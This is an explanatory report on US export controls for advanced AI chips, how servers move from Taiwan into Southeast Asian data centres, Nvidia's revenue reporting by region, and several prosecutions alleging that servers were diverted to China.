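# AI chip distribution in the Indo-Pacific and the gaps in export control enforcement

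## The chips, the export rules and the meaning of an enforcement gap

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time its stated policy was to refuse one. The chips still reach China. Many of the known cases began with a seemingly lawful sale to a company in Singapore, Malaysia or another country where the sale needed no licence, and the chips were then sent on to China. Other chips stay in Southeast Asia permanently, and Chinese companies rent time on them remotely.

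The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. In a *Criminal Complaint* from a Texas case, BIS special agent Christopher O'Neill (2025) swore that a Houston company had bought at least $60 million worth of Nvidia chips and that shipping records traced them to mainland China and Hong Kong, some by way of Singapore and Malaysia. These are allegations, since an affidavit of this kind only has to show probable cause.

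### Chips, servers and computing power

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does a very large number of simple calculations at once. A data-centre GPU is built to train and run AI models. The Texas case concerns Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200; the B200 and B300 are newer and faster. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and all five chips contain circuits that specialise in this.

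Buyers rarely handle individual chips. Several GPUs, usually eight, sit on a baseboard, which a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Gigabyte builds into an AI server with ordinary processors, memory and cooling. The largest designs fill a rack with 72 GPUs.

Training a large model takes more arithmetic than one chip or server can do in a useful time. A US rule of January 2025 singled out models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2025). An H100 performs at most about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so one chip would need some 1,600 years to do that many. Ten thousand would need about two months at constant full speed, which no real cluster sustains. A handful of smuggled servers therefore matters much less to US policy than a steady flow of them or a big data centre for rent. The Bureau of Industry and Security is concerned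 about computing power on this scale because it can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, US rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

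A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, which is why the formula multiplies by two. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 does 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. A chip usually does about half as many operations a second when the numbers are twice as long, so multiplying by the bit length gives it about the same score at either length.

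The main legal threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and an H100 scores more than three times that. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts a B300 at roughly 54,000 and a rack of 72 at 3,888,000, or about 246 H100-equivalents. TPP measures only arithmetic, so the H200 has the same score as the H100, although it has more memory and is better for many jobs.

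### How US law reaches a server abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change who has an item or what they use it for within the same foreign country. The act applies to foreign persons as well as Americans, so a Singaporean trader who sends an H100 server to Shenzhen needs a US licence just as a Californian exporter would.

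The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to a chip made in a factory in Taiwan, even if a Taiwanese company builds it into a server and a Malaysian company buys the server. Under this rule, an item made entirely outside the United States, with no American parts, falls under US law if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment that embodies American designs. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a lawyer's guide to a later set of chip rules, calls even this basic version "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". The version for advanced chips now applies to every destination, and BIS kept it that way in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

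Whether a shipment needs a licence depends first on which numbered category of the US control list it falls into. Category 3A090 holds advanced chips, and 4A090 holds computers and assemblies that contain them. O'Neill places a bare A100 in 3A090 and the H100, the H200 and their baseboards in 4A090. Complete servers often belong to other categories for other reasons, such as encryption. In 2023 BIS added a paragraph ending in ".z" to each of those categories (Mondaq, 2023), so a controlled chip remains controlled when it is built into a larger machine. A Supermicro server with A100 boards, for example, is a 5A002.z item.

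Besides the item itself, the destination, end user and end use determine whether an export needs a licence. BIS sorts destinations into country groups, and group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. Two separate tests apply to the end user. The first is where the company has its headquarters. Since 17 November 2023, a firm whose head office or ultimate parent is in China has needed a licence wherever it takes delivery. The second is the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. BIS generally presumes that it will refuse applications for these licences.

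A company on the Entity List can easily avoid the restrictions by setting up another company. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list to any firm at least half owned by listed organisations, and its *News and Updates* (2026) described the change as closing a significant loophole. Within weeks BIS (2025) suspended the extension for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless renewed. BIS can also list a foreign company that has broken no US law if it finds the company acts against US security or foreign policy interests. The law firm Crowell & Moring compares this power to a secondary sanction, which penalises outsiders for dealings that US law does not itself cover.

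End-use controls generally bind only a person with "knowledge" of the end use. US export law defines the word broadly, so it covers a seller who is aware that the use is highly probable or who deliberately avoids finding out. The criminal smuggling statute likewise punishes those who act "fraudulently or knowingly". A licence requirement based on destination is simpler, since a server bound for Hanoi needs a licence whatever the seller believes about the buyer.

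This difference matters in a chain of resellers. Suppose a server maker receives an order from a company in Singapore, checks the paperwork, finds nothing wrong and ships. If the buyer was a front and the servers end up in Beijing, the server maker may have committed no crime. Prosecutors would have to show that it knew about the diversion or deliberately avoided finding out.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

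The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, applied to China, including Hong Kong, and to Macau. They covered a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making models for the Chinese market that the controls did not cover.

A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of data exchange. From 17 November 2023 a chip fell into the strictest category if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was 1,600 or more and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area) was at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from making up the difference with a larger number of small chips. The same rule introduced the headquarters test and extended the licence requirement to some forty more countries, because BIS had seen Chinese buyers use third countries to get round the original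 controls. For those under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, BIS would presume refusal. For the rest, including Vietnam, it would presume approval unless the buyer's headquarters or parent was in China or another embargoed country, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with an exception for companies from eighteen favoured partners and a cap on the total for many of the other countries. The eighteen included Taiwan but not Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam or India. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. It never did, though the text remained in the regulations for another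 eighteen months. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight describe the state of the rules a year after the announcement as uncertain.

One part of the confusion directly affects Southeast Asia. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could question whether the older test still applied. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported doubts over whether Chinese AI companies had been able to buy top Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that the test had applied continuously since 2023. BIS also said in the guidance that bona fide data centre operators did not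 have to stop using hardware they already had, a considerable concession if some of it should never have been shipped to them.

The United States meanwhile loosened its policy towards China itself. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that it would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review. Applicants must show, among other things, that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The presence of an H200 in Shanghai is therefore no longer evidence of a crime in itself, though exporting one there without a licence is still a crime.

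The November 2026 rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, adds a licence requirement for five countries and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Five countries under the rules

The table shows whether a shipment of advanced chips needs a US licence based on its destination alone. It excludes the worldwide requirement that BIS never enforced. The country groups are those listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* as of August 2026.

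| Destination | Country groups that matter | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | A:6, D:3 | No licence | No licence |
| Singapore | A:6 | No licence | Licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US |
| Malaysia | None in A or D | No licence | Licence, with the same exception |
| Vietnam | D:1, D:3 | Licence, since November 2023 | Licence |
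| India | A:5 | No licence | No licence |

A buyer with its headquarters or parent company in China needs a licence in all five.

Under the 2023 rule, chip exports to a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 needed a licence unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners. Taiwan is in D:3, which concerns chemical and biological goods and has no effect on chips. Malaysia was in none of these groups, so chips could go there without a licence. The November 2026 rule names Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil in the licensing provision, so exports to Singapore need a licence even though it belongs to a partner group. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), this is the first time these five markets have faced such a requirement.

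Vietnam is not on the list of five, but it has been under a licence requirement since 2023, and the new rule mostly brings its neighbours up to the same level, according to *越南未列美晶片新增管制名單* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Lawyers describe Vietnam's position between May 2025 and November 2026 a little differently. Morrison Foerster write that the new rule "restores" the requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, while Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), treat it as one that already existed. In February 2026 President Trump said he would direct agencies to consider taking Vietnam out of D:1 and D:3, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council (2026), but the August list still had it in both.

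### Three kinds of gap

The law may allow a Chinese company to use a restricted chip, so such use does not necessarily mean that enforcement failed.

Renting is the main example of such a gap in the law. The 2023 rule restricted shipments "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not expressly mention a Chinese company that bought no hardware but paid a data centre in Malaysia for computing time. Companies took this to be lawful, and *BIS Interim Final Rule* (A&O Shearman, 2026) describes how Chinese firms rented capacity abroad that they could not have bought. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap, but renting below a set amount stays outside the new control.

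BIS now says that "for an entity" has always covered shipments to a data centre where a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight note that the agency advises anyone in breach to come forward. If BIS is right, the law already covered part of the apparent gap but was not enforced. Morrison Foerster reasonably call the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable", because although the 2023 wording can support BIS's reading, a reader would have been unlikely to infer the 50 percent test from it without guidance. The status of the older rental deals is uncertain until a court rules on the question.

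A gap in jurisdiction, by contrast, arises when US law forbids conduct that is legal where it happens. A company in Kuala Lumpur that re-exports a server to China without a licence breaks US law. If it breaks no Malaysian law, Malaysian police and customs have no legal grounds of their own to stop the shipment, and American agents have no power to stop it there either. The US can put the company on the Entity List, charge the people involved in the hope of arresting them when they travel, or put pressure on the Malaysian government. The November 2026 rule includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US system.

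The last gap is in detection, where both US and local law forbid the conduct but nobody notices in time, usually because the paperwork is false. A trader who lies to customs or defrauds a supplier may break local law even in a country that does not control the re-export itself. The Texas case shows that the problem exists inside the United States too. The US filing system depends on exporters to describe their own cargo truthfully, and O'Neill alleges that the conspirators described the GPUs as adapters and other ordinary goods. He alleges that the scheme began in about November 2023. Agents learned of the pallets in a New Jersey warehouse on 10 May 2025, so by that account it had been running for about a year and a half.

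The same transaction can fall into different kinds of gap as the rules change. For example, before 17 November 2023 a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy H100 servers for its own use in Malaysia without a US licence, so there was nothing to enforce. After that date, US law prohibited the sale without a licence, regardless of Malaysian law. From May 2025 until the guidance of May 2026, some exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. If the subsidiary hid its parent from the seller, the seller might never have known to ask whether the sale needed a licence.

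## How an AI server travels from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Southeast Asia

A buyer's hidden parent company can be harder for a seller to spot when more companies stand between the seller and the buyer. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors, system integrators and cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, so it seldom deals directly with the end user.

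The table shows a typical sequence of steps for an eight-GPU server that a server maker assembles in Taiwan and a cloud company installs in Johor, the Malaysian state across the border from Singapore. Contracts differ, especially on when ownership passes.

| Step | Usual owner of the goods | Knowledge of the end user | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes and packages the chip | Nvidia, once TSMC delivers | None | Production lot, chip identification number |
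| A contract manufacturer mounts eight GPUs on a baseboard | Nvidia | Usually none | Serial numbers of the board and GPUs |
| A server maker builds and sells the server | Server maker | The name its buyer gives | Order, parts list with serial numbers, delivery address |
| A distributor resells it | Distributor | Its own buyer, and any end user that buyer declares | Invoice, end-user statement |
| A freight forwarder moves it | Seller or buyer | The delivery address | Air waybill |
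| It clears customs in Taiwan and Malaysia | Seller or buyer | The named importer | Export and import declarations |
| A data centre installs it | Cloud company, or a bank that leases it the server | The cloud company knows its own customers | Site inventory, rental contracts, network logs |

### From the chip to the server

Nvidia designs chips but has no factory to make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, etches the circuits onto silicon wafers. Each GPU then goes into a package with stacks of fast memory, because without memory beside it, the GPU would sit idle most of the time until data arrived. Some production is moving to the United States. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) describes chipmaking with TSMC in Arizona and server assembly with Foxconn and Wistron in Texas, both still growing.

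In its accounts, Nvidia calls the companies that buy from it "direct customers". These include server makers, distributors and some cloud companies. "Indirect customers" buy Nvidia products through them. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the year to January 2026, attributes 22 percent of revenue to one direct customer and 14 percent to another. Nvidia therefore knows its biggest direct customers well, but it is harder for it to know the companies they sell to.

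The server maker's parts list links Nvidia's records to the server's later history by matching the GPUs' serial numbers to that of the finished machine. From then on, papers and labels normally identify the server rather than its GPUs. To check which GPUs are inside, somebody has to open the case or switch the machine on.

### From the server maker to the data centre

A large cloud company can order straight from the server maker. Smaller buyers often go through a distributor, which holds stock, gives credit and handles repairs. The distributor also sits between the server maker and the end user, and it has a commercial reason to say little about its customers, since the server maker might otherwise sell to them directly.

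The freight forwarder arranges transport and never owns the goods. Customs officers see a description, a value, a tariff code and the name of an importer, who may be acting for somebody else.

US agencies have legal powers over this journey but limited information about it. In the Texas case, investigators could compare the cargo with the exporter's filings. But a server flown from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur doesn't pass through a US port, so nobody has to file anything with the US government, and until 19 November 2026 the sale usually needed no licence either. BIS could therefore know nothing about a delivery, lawful or unlawful, until it asked a company or another government for the records.

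A server may sit unused after delivery. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months at a data centre, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). After installation, one company may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may rent the computing power.

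### Where the bill goes and where the chips go

Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records reported in IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. About $3 billion of that was computers with chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. The recipients included Megaspeed and Aolani, cloud companies that serve the Chinese groups Alibaba and ByteDance. One sale to Megaspeed could involve a seller in California, a head office in Singapore, a data centre in Malaysia and a user in China, without any server entering China. The trade records do not establish that any restricted chip entered China.

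Nvidia used to divide its revenue by the customer's billing address, which made Singapore look like a very large market. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to customers there, up from $6.8 billion a year earlier, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of its revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere*. The share of revenue billed to Singapore reached 22 percent in the quarter to July 2025. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties* reports that orders from US-based customers made up over 99 percent of that quarter's Singapore-billed revenue from export-controlled data-centre products.

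These figures, which are Nvidia's own, explain much of the gap. They do not show where the chips went, because a "US-based customer" can be an American cloud company with a data centre in Johor.

Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary recorded a much larger figure, $104 billion, which counts its sales whatever the customer's address. Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), which quotes the Financial Times, reports that the subsidiary booked $117.8 billion in the year to January 2026. Subtracting $13.6 billion of sales to another Nvidia company leaves $104 billion, nearly half of Nvidia's worldwide revenue. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* puts the increase over the previous year at 72 percent, so the subsidiary must have booked about $60 billion in the year when Nvidia billed only $23.7 billion to customers in Singapore. Press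 reports sometimes confuse the subsidiary's sales with the amount billed to customers in Singapore. Neither figure measures how many chips entered Singapore.

In November 2025 Nvidia began sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of by billing address, and stopped reporting Singapore separately. It also recalculated earlier years. In the new figures for the year to January 2025, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together account for only $4.4 billion. At least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore that year must therefore have come from customers headquartered in those three places.

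Most of the shift was probably towards the United States, whose total for that year rose from $61.3 billion to $77.5 billion. China's total rose by $7.9 billion, which means Chinese-owned customers were paying for far more Nvidia products through addresses outside China than the old table showed. This doesn't prove a breach, because the total covers everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards and chips that needed no licence. But a table organised by headquarters draws attention to Chinese ownership that a table organised by billing address can hide.

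The new method classifies sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, so if Dell buys GPUs and builds them into servers for a Malaysian data centre, the sale counts as American. Nvidia warns in its note that the end customer and the shipping location may both differ from the headquarters. It estimates that 76 percent of data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe.

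In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, which US authorities were investigating over possible diversion. Nvidia left Singapore out of the second quarterly revenue table after that, and the timing has made senators suspicious. *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the accounting professor Shiva Rajgopal, who says that public information cannot show whether one caused the other.

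Huang told the Senate that the change helped shareholders understand where Nvidia was shipping its chips, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia*, but the new table may not show that, according to the note in Nvidia's accounts. He also said that Singapore's share "has never been 22 percent". That is very likely true of where chips end up but wrong about billing, since Nvidia itself published the figure.

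### Why so much of the trade is lawful

Companies had good reasons to route this trade through Singapore and Malaysia long before export controls. Huang told senators that technology companies locate their billing and purchasing in Singapore because of its tax treaties. A group that buys hardware for several countries can also negotiate one contract there, borrow from international banks and pay one set of invoices. Low tax on Nvidia's own profits is a weaker reason, because its Singapore subsidiary made a profit of only $53 million on that $117.8 billion of revenue.

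Singapore's port and airport make it a natural place to collect and forward goods, so electronics often pass through on their way to users elsewhere. Malaysia has had chip testing and packaging plants for decades, and a large trade in components is ordinary there. The growth of data centres better explains the trade in finished AI servers, which has little to do with these plants.

Beven's article for The Economist, *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, describes Johor as a place with cheap land and electricity, where permits are easier to get than in Singapore. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have set up there. The property consultancy Knight Frank counted 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Johor in early 2021 and more than 1,500 in 2024, including sites under construction or only planned.

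According to customs figures, Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. Almost $2 billion of that left in March alone. Buyers had a lawful reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule's caps were due to take effect on 15 May.

If an eight-GPU server costs $400,000, then $3.6 billion buys 9,000 of them, which need roughly 100 megawatts of power before cooling. Johor's planned capacity was many times that, although it can't run servers until it is built. Malaysia's total is therefore plausible as ordinary investment, and on its own it is poor evidence either that servers were smuggled or that they all stayed in the country.

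The same comparison is more useful for a single company. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed had imported and the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. Such a mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as servers waiting for a building, but it gives investigators specific hardware to look for.

Much of the demand behind the boom comes from Chinese companies that rent servers. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to three people cited in the CNA report. It is unclear whether the halt is temporary.

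### What Nvidia could see

Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the leak occurred "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". According to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*, he also said that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey export controls but has very little visibility after they resell the systems.

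If Nvidia sells to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a cloud company, the cloud company is three sales removed from Nvidia. Nvidia's sales records end with the server maker. The server maker can match the GPUs to a server and a delivery address, and the distributor knows who bought the server next. Each company keeps its records separately. Anyone who combined them could trace a server only as far as the last buyer who told the truth, so even a complete set can fail to identify the real end user if a buyer names a false one.

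Nvidia nevertheless knows more about where its products go than its invoices show. It has said what share of Singapore-billed orders came from US-based customers and estimated the end customers behind its Taiwanese sales, both of which required information from further down the supply chain. It also visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia. According to Huang, Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all the boxes, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put the company on a no-sale list. If the reports of the November halt are right, Nvidia can also stop a server maker from delivering to an entire country.

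The case also shows how slowly that knowledge led to action. *I need to be more careful* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that he learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", at least five months before the no-sale decision. In December 2026 he said Nvidia was still learning "in real time" about the companies connected with it. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

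An executive at a server manufacturer told The Economist that verifying every end user was "practically impossible". That is easy to believe, since millions of chips are sold each year, but it is a weaker excuse for missing any problems at Megaspeed, which had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

Huang agreed at the hearing to give the committee a full accounting of Nvidia's revenue from Singapore, Malaysia and the rest of Southeast Asia, and of the chips sold or shipped there. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren have separately asked where Nvidia shipped the chips it billed to Singapore, and they want an answer by 14 December.

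## How servers are diverted to China

Huang said the diversion happens several sales down the chain from Nvidia. In the largest US prosecution so far, the alleged diversion was at the server maker Supermicro, only one sale from Nvidia. Prosecutors accuse a Supermicro co-founder of helping to sell about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that sent large numbers of them on to China. Some smaller cases involve a front company with a vacant office or an unlikely line of business, which an attentive seller could have noticed.

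Most of what follows comes from prosecutors. Allegations in an indictment are unproven unless the defendant admits them or is convicted. At least two men and one company in these cases have pleaded guilty.

### The Supermicro case

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment in March 2026. It names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

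According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to Company-1 through its own site in Taiwan. A logistics firm then put them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China without a US licence. The chips included H100s, H200s and B200s, according to Nonproarchive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

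Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice has not said how much of that reached China in total, though press reports often treat the whole amount as smuggled. It gives a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of goods reached China. The buyers may have been hurrying then to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, like lawful buyers in Malaysia that spring.

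Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, identifies Company-1 as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and names the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with Supermicro or OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

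Company-1 brought Supermicro nearly $100 million in revenue in the quarter to June 2024, and the sudden growth led Supermicro's compliance staff to pause shipments that October and carry out an audit. They paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold, at about the time the $510 million of servers began moving to China. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

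Supermicro's staff rightly asked whether the buyer had anywhere to put the servers, but the check failed because colleagues with an interest in the sales could influence the answer. Company-1 was at one point Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer, so a long hold would have been expensive.

In August 2025, Supermicro sent auditors to see the hardware. They recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas that the defendants had set up in a rented warehouse after the real servers had left for China. Company-1 paid for one auditor's entertainment during the visit, according to Bloomberg's account of the indictment.

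Even 2,107 real servers would have left much of the $2.5 billion purchase unexplained. They would have had to cost about $1.2 million each to reach that total, more than four times the price of an H100 server in the Earthmade case described below. Newer servers cost more than an H100 server, but not four times as much. The audit may have covered only some of the orders, but comparing the count with Supermicro's own sales records would have been an easy test.

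Several days after the audit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. It conducted its own end-use check in December. The day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the BIS officer's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Both inspections relied on seeing boxes and labels in a warehouse. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would have exposed the replicas.

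Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court will sentence him in September 2027, and his plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes reported in December that he is next due in court on 3 May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large, although Bloomberg reported in May that he had also pleaded not guilty.

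Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't settle what Liaw knew or did. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said in August that an independent investigation had found its current senior managers unaware of the arrangement, according to UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*.

### How much power the servers would have needed

False leases mattered because servers bought on this scale need a lot of electricity. Earthmade allegedly ordered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers. Each draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so together they would need about 90 megawatts before cooling.

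Some of Company-1's servers had B200s, which cost more and use more power, about 14 kilowatts for an eight-chip server. If the average price was $400,000 per server, the estimated number of servers would fall to 6,250, and they would need between 60 and 90 megawatts, depending on the mix of chips.

Bangkok had 105 megawatts of data-centre capacity in operation in early 2025, according to a securities firm's estimate in the Bangkok Post's *Maybank dubs Thailand the region's next frontier*. Company-1 would have needed well over half of that. Estimates for the whole country vary, evidently because they count different things. Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit* gives about 350 megawatts for 2024, while the research firm BMI found 216 in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese technology site TechNode. On these figures, Company-1's servers would have taken up somewhere between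 a sixth and two-fifths of Thailand's capacity.

These totals cover all types of data centre, including those used for web hosting and corporate storage. Thailand's capacity for AI servers, which need far more power and cooling per rack, must have been even smaller.

The $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks would have needed around 18 megawatts of power. Bangkok's data centres that rent space to other companies added 46 megawatts in all of 2024, according to Mondaq. OBON had announced only one small data centre in the city.

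The paperwork allegedly named Company-1 as the end user, and an end user on this scale needs a very large electricity connection. The building's owner or the local power company could have said whether one existed. A distributor, by contrast, can buy more servers than it can run because it resells them. One person told Bloomberg that OBON was among the suppliers of Siam AI, the Thai cloud company it had helped to create. Siam AI says it had no part in any smuggling.

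### Earthmade Computer

On 1 October 2026 federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology supplier near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announces an indictment that accuses him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. An FBI official said he sold them to the Chinese government. Lui faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. These allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

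Prosecutors say that Lui and others gave manufacturers documents naming end users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports needed no licence at the time. A packing list showed the 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

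Anyone who checked only the first shipment would have found nothing wrong, because the servers did leave for Malaysia. To detect the diversion, either the manufacturer had to confirm that the named end user existed and had received the servers, or someone in Malaysia had to inspect the second shipment.

Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade over $176 million in the first ten months of 2024. The payments were another warning sign, because shipping companies normally charge for carrying goods and don't buy them. Earthmade's bank could see who was paying but had no particular reason to see the end-user statements, while the manufacturer saw the statements but not the payments.

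### Operation Gatekeeper

O'Neill's affidavit came out of a Texas investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

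The US Attorney in Houston described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025). It had done no business since its founding in 2014 and operated from a vacant office suite (Covering Katy News, *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*), yet its first deal was for $10.8 million of chips. The supplier in North Carolina had Hsu's signed acknowledgement that the goods could not leave the country without a licence, but a look at Hao Global's accounts or a visit to its office would have shown that it was an implausible buyer.

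The chips from that first deal flew to Singapore in November 2024 and then went on to Hong Kong. The shipping papers described them as "Computer Servers".

Other defendants in the operation allegedly went further and disguised the goods. O'Neill alleges that Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, hired workers to cover Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. A shipping company then made export filings that matched the new labels. It stated that the goods needed no licence, left the control category blank and gave an air freight facility near Toronto as the final destination. The exporter named in the filings had an address at a co-working space in Colorado, but nobody there had heard of it.

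For two months, the filing system accepted entries that described the cargo as adapters, until agents seized more than $30 million of GPUs and other equipment at a New Jersey warehouse. Officials cannot open every such box, but they could check whether a first-time exporter has a real office before its cargo leaves.

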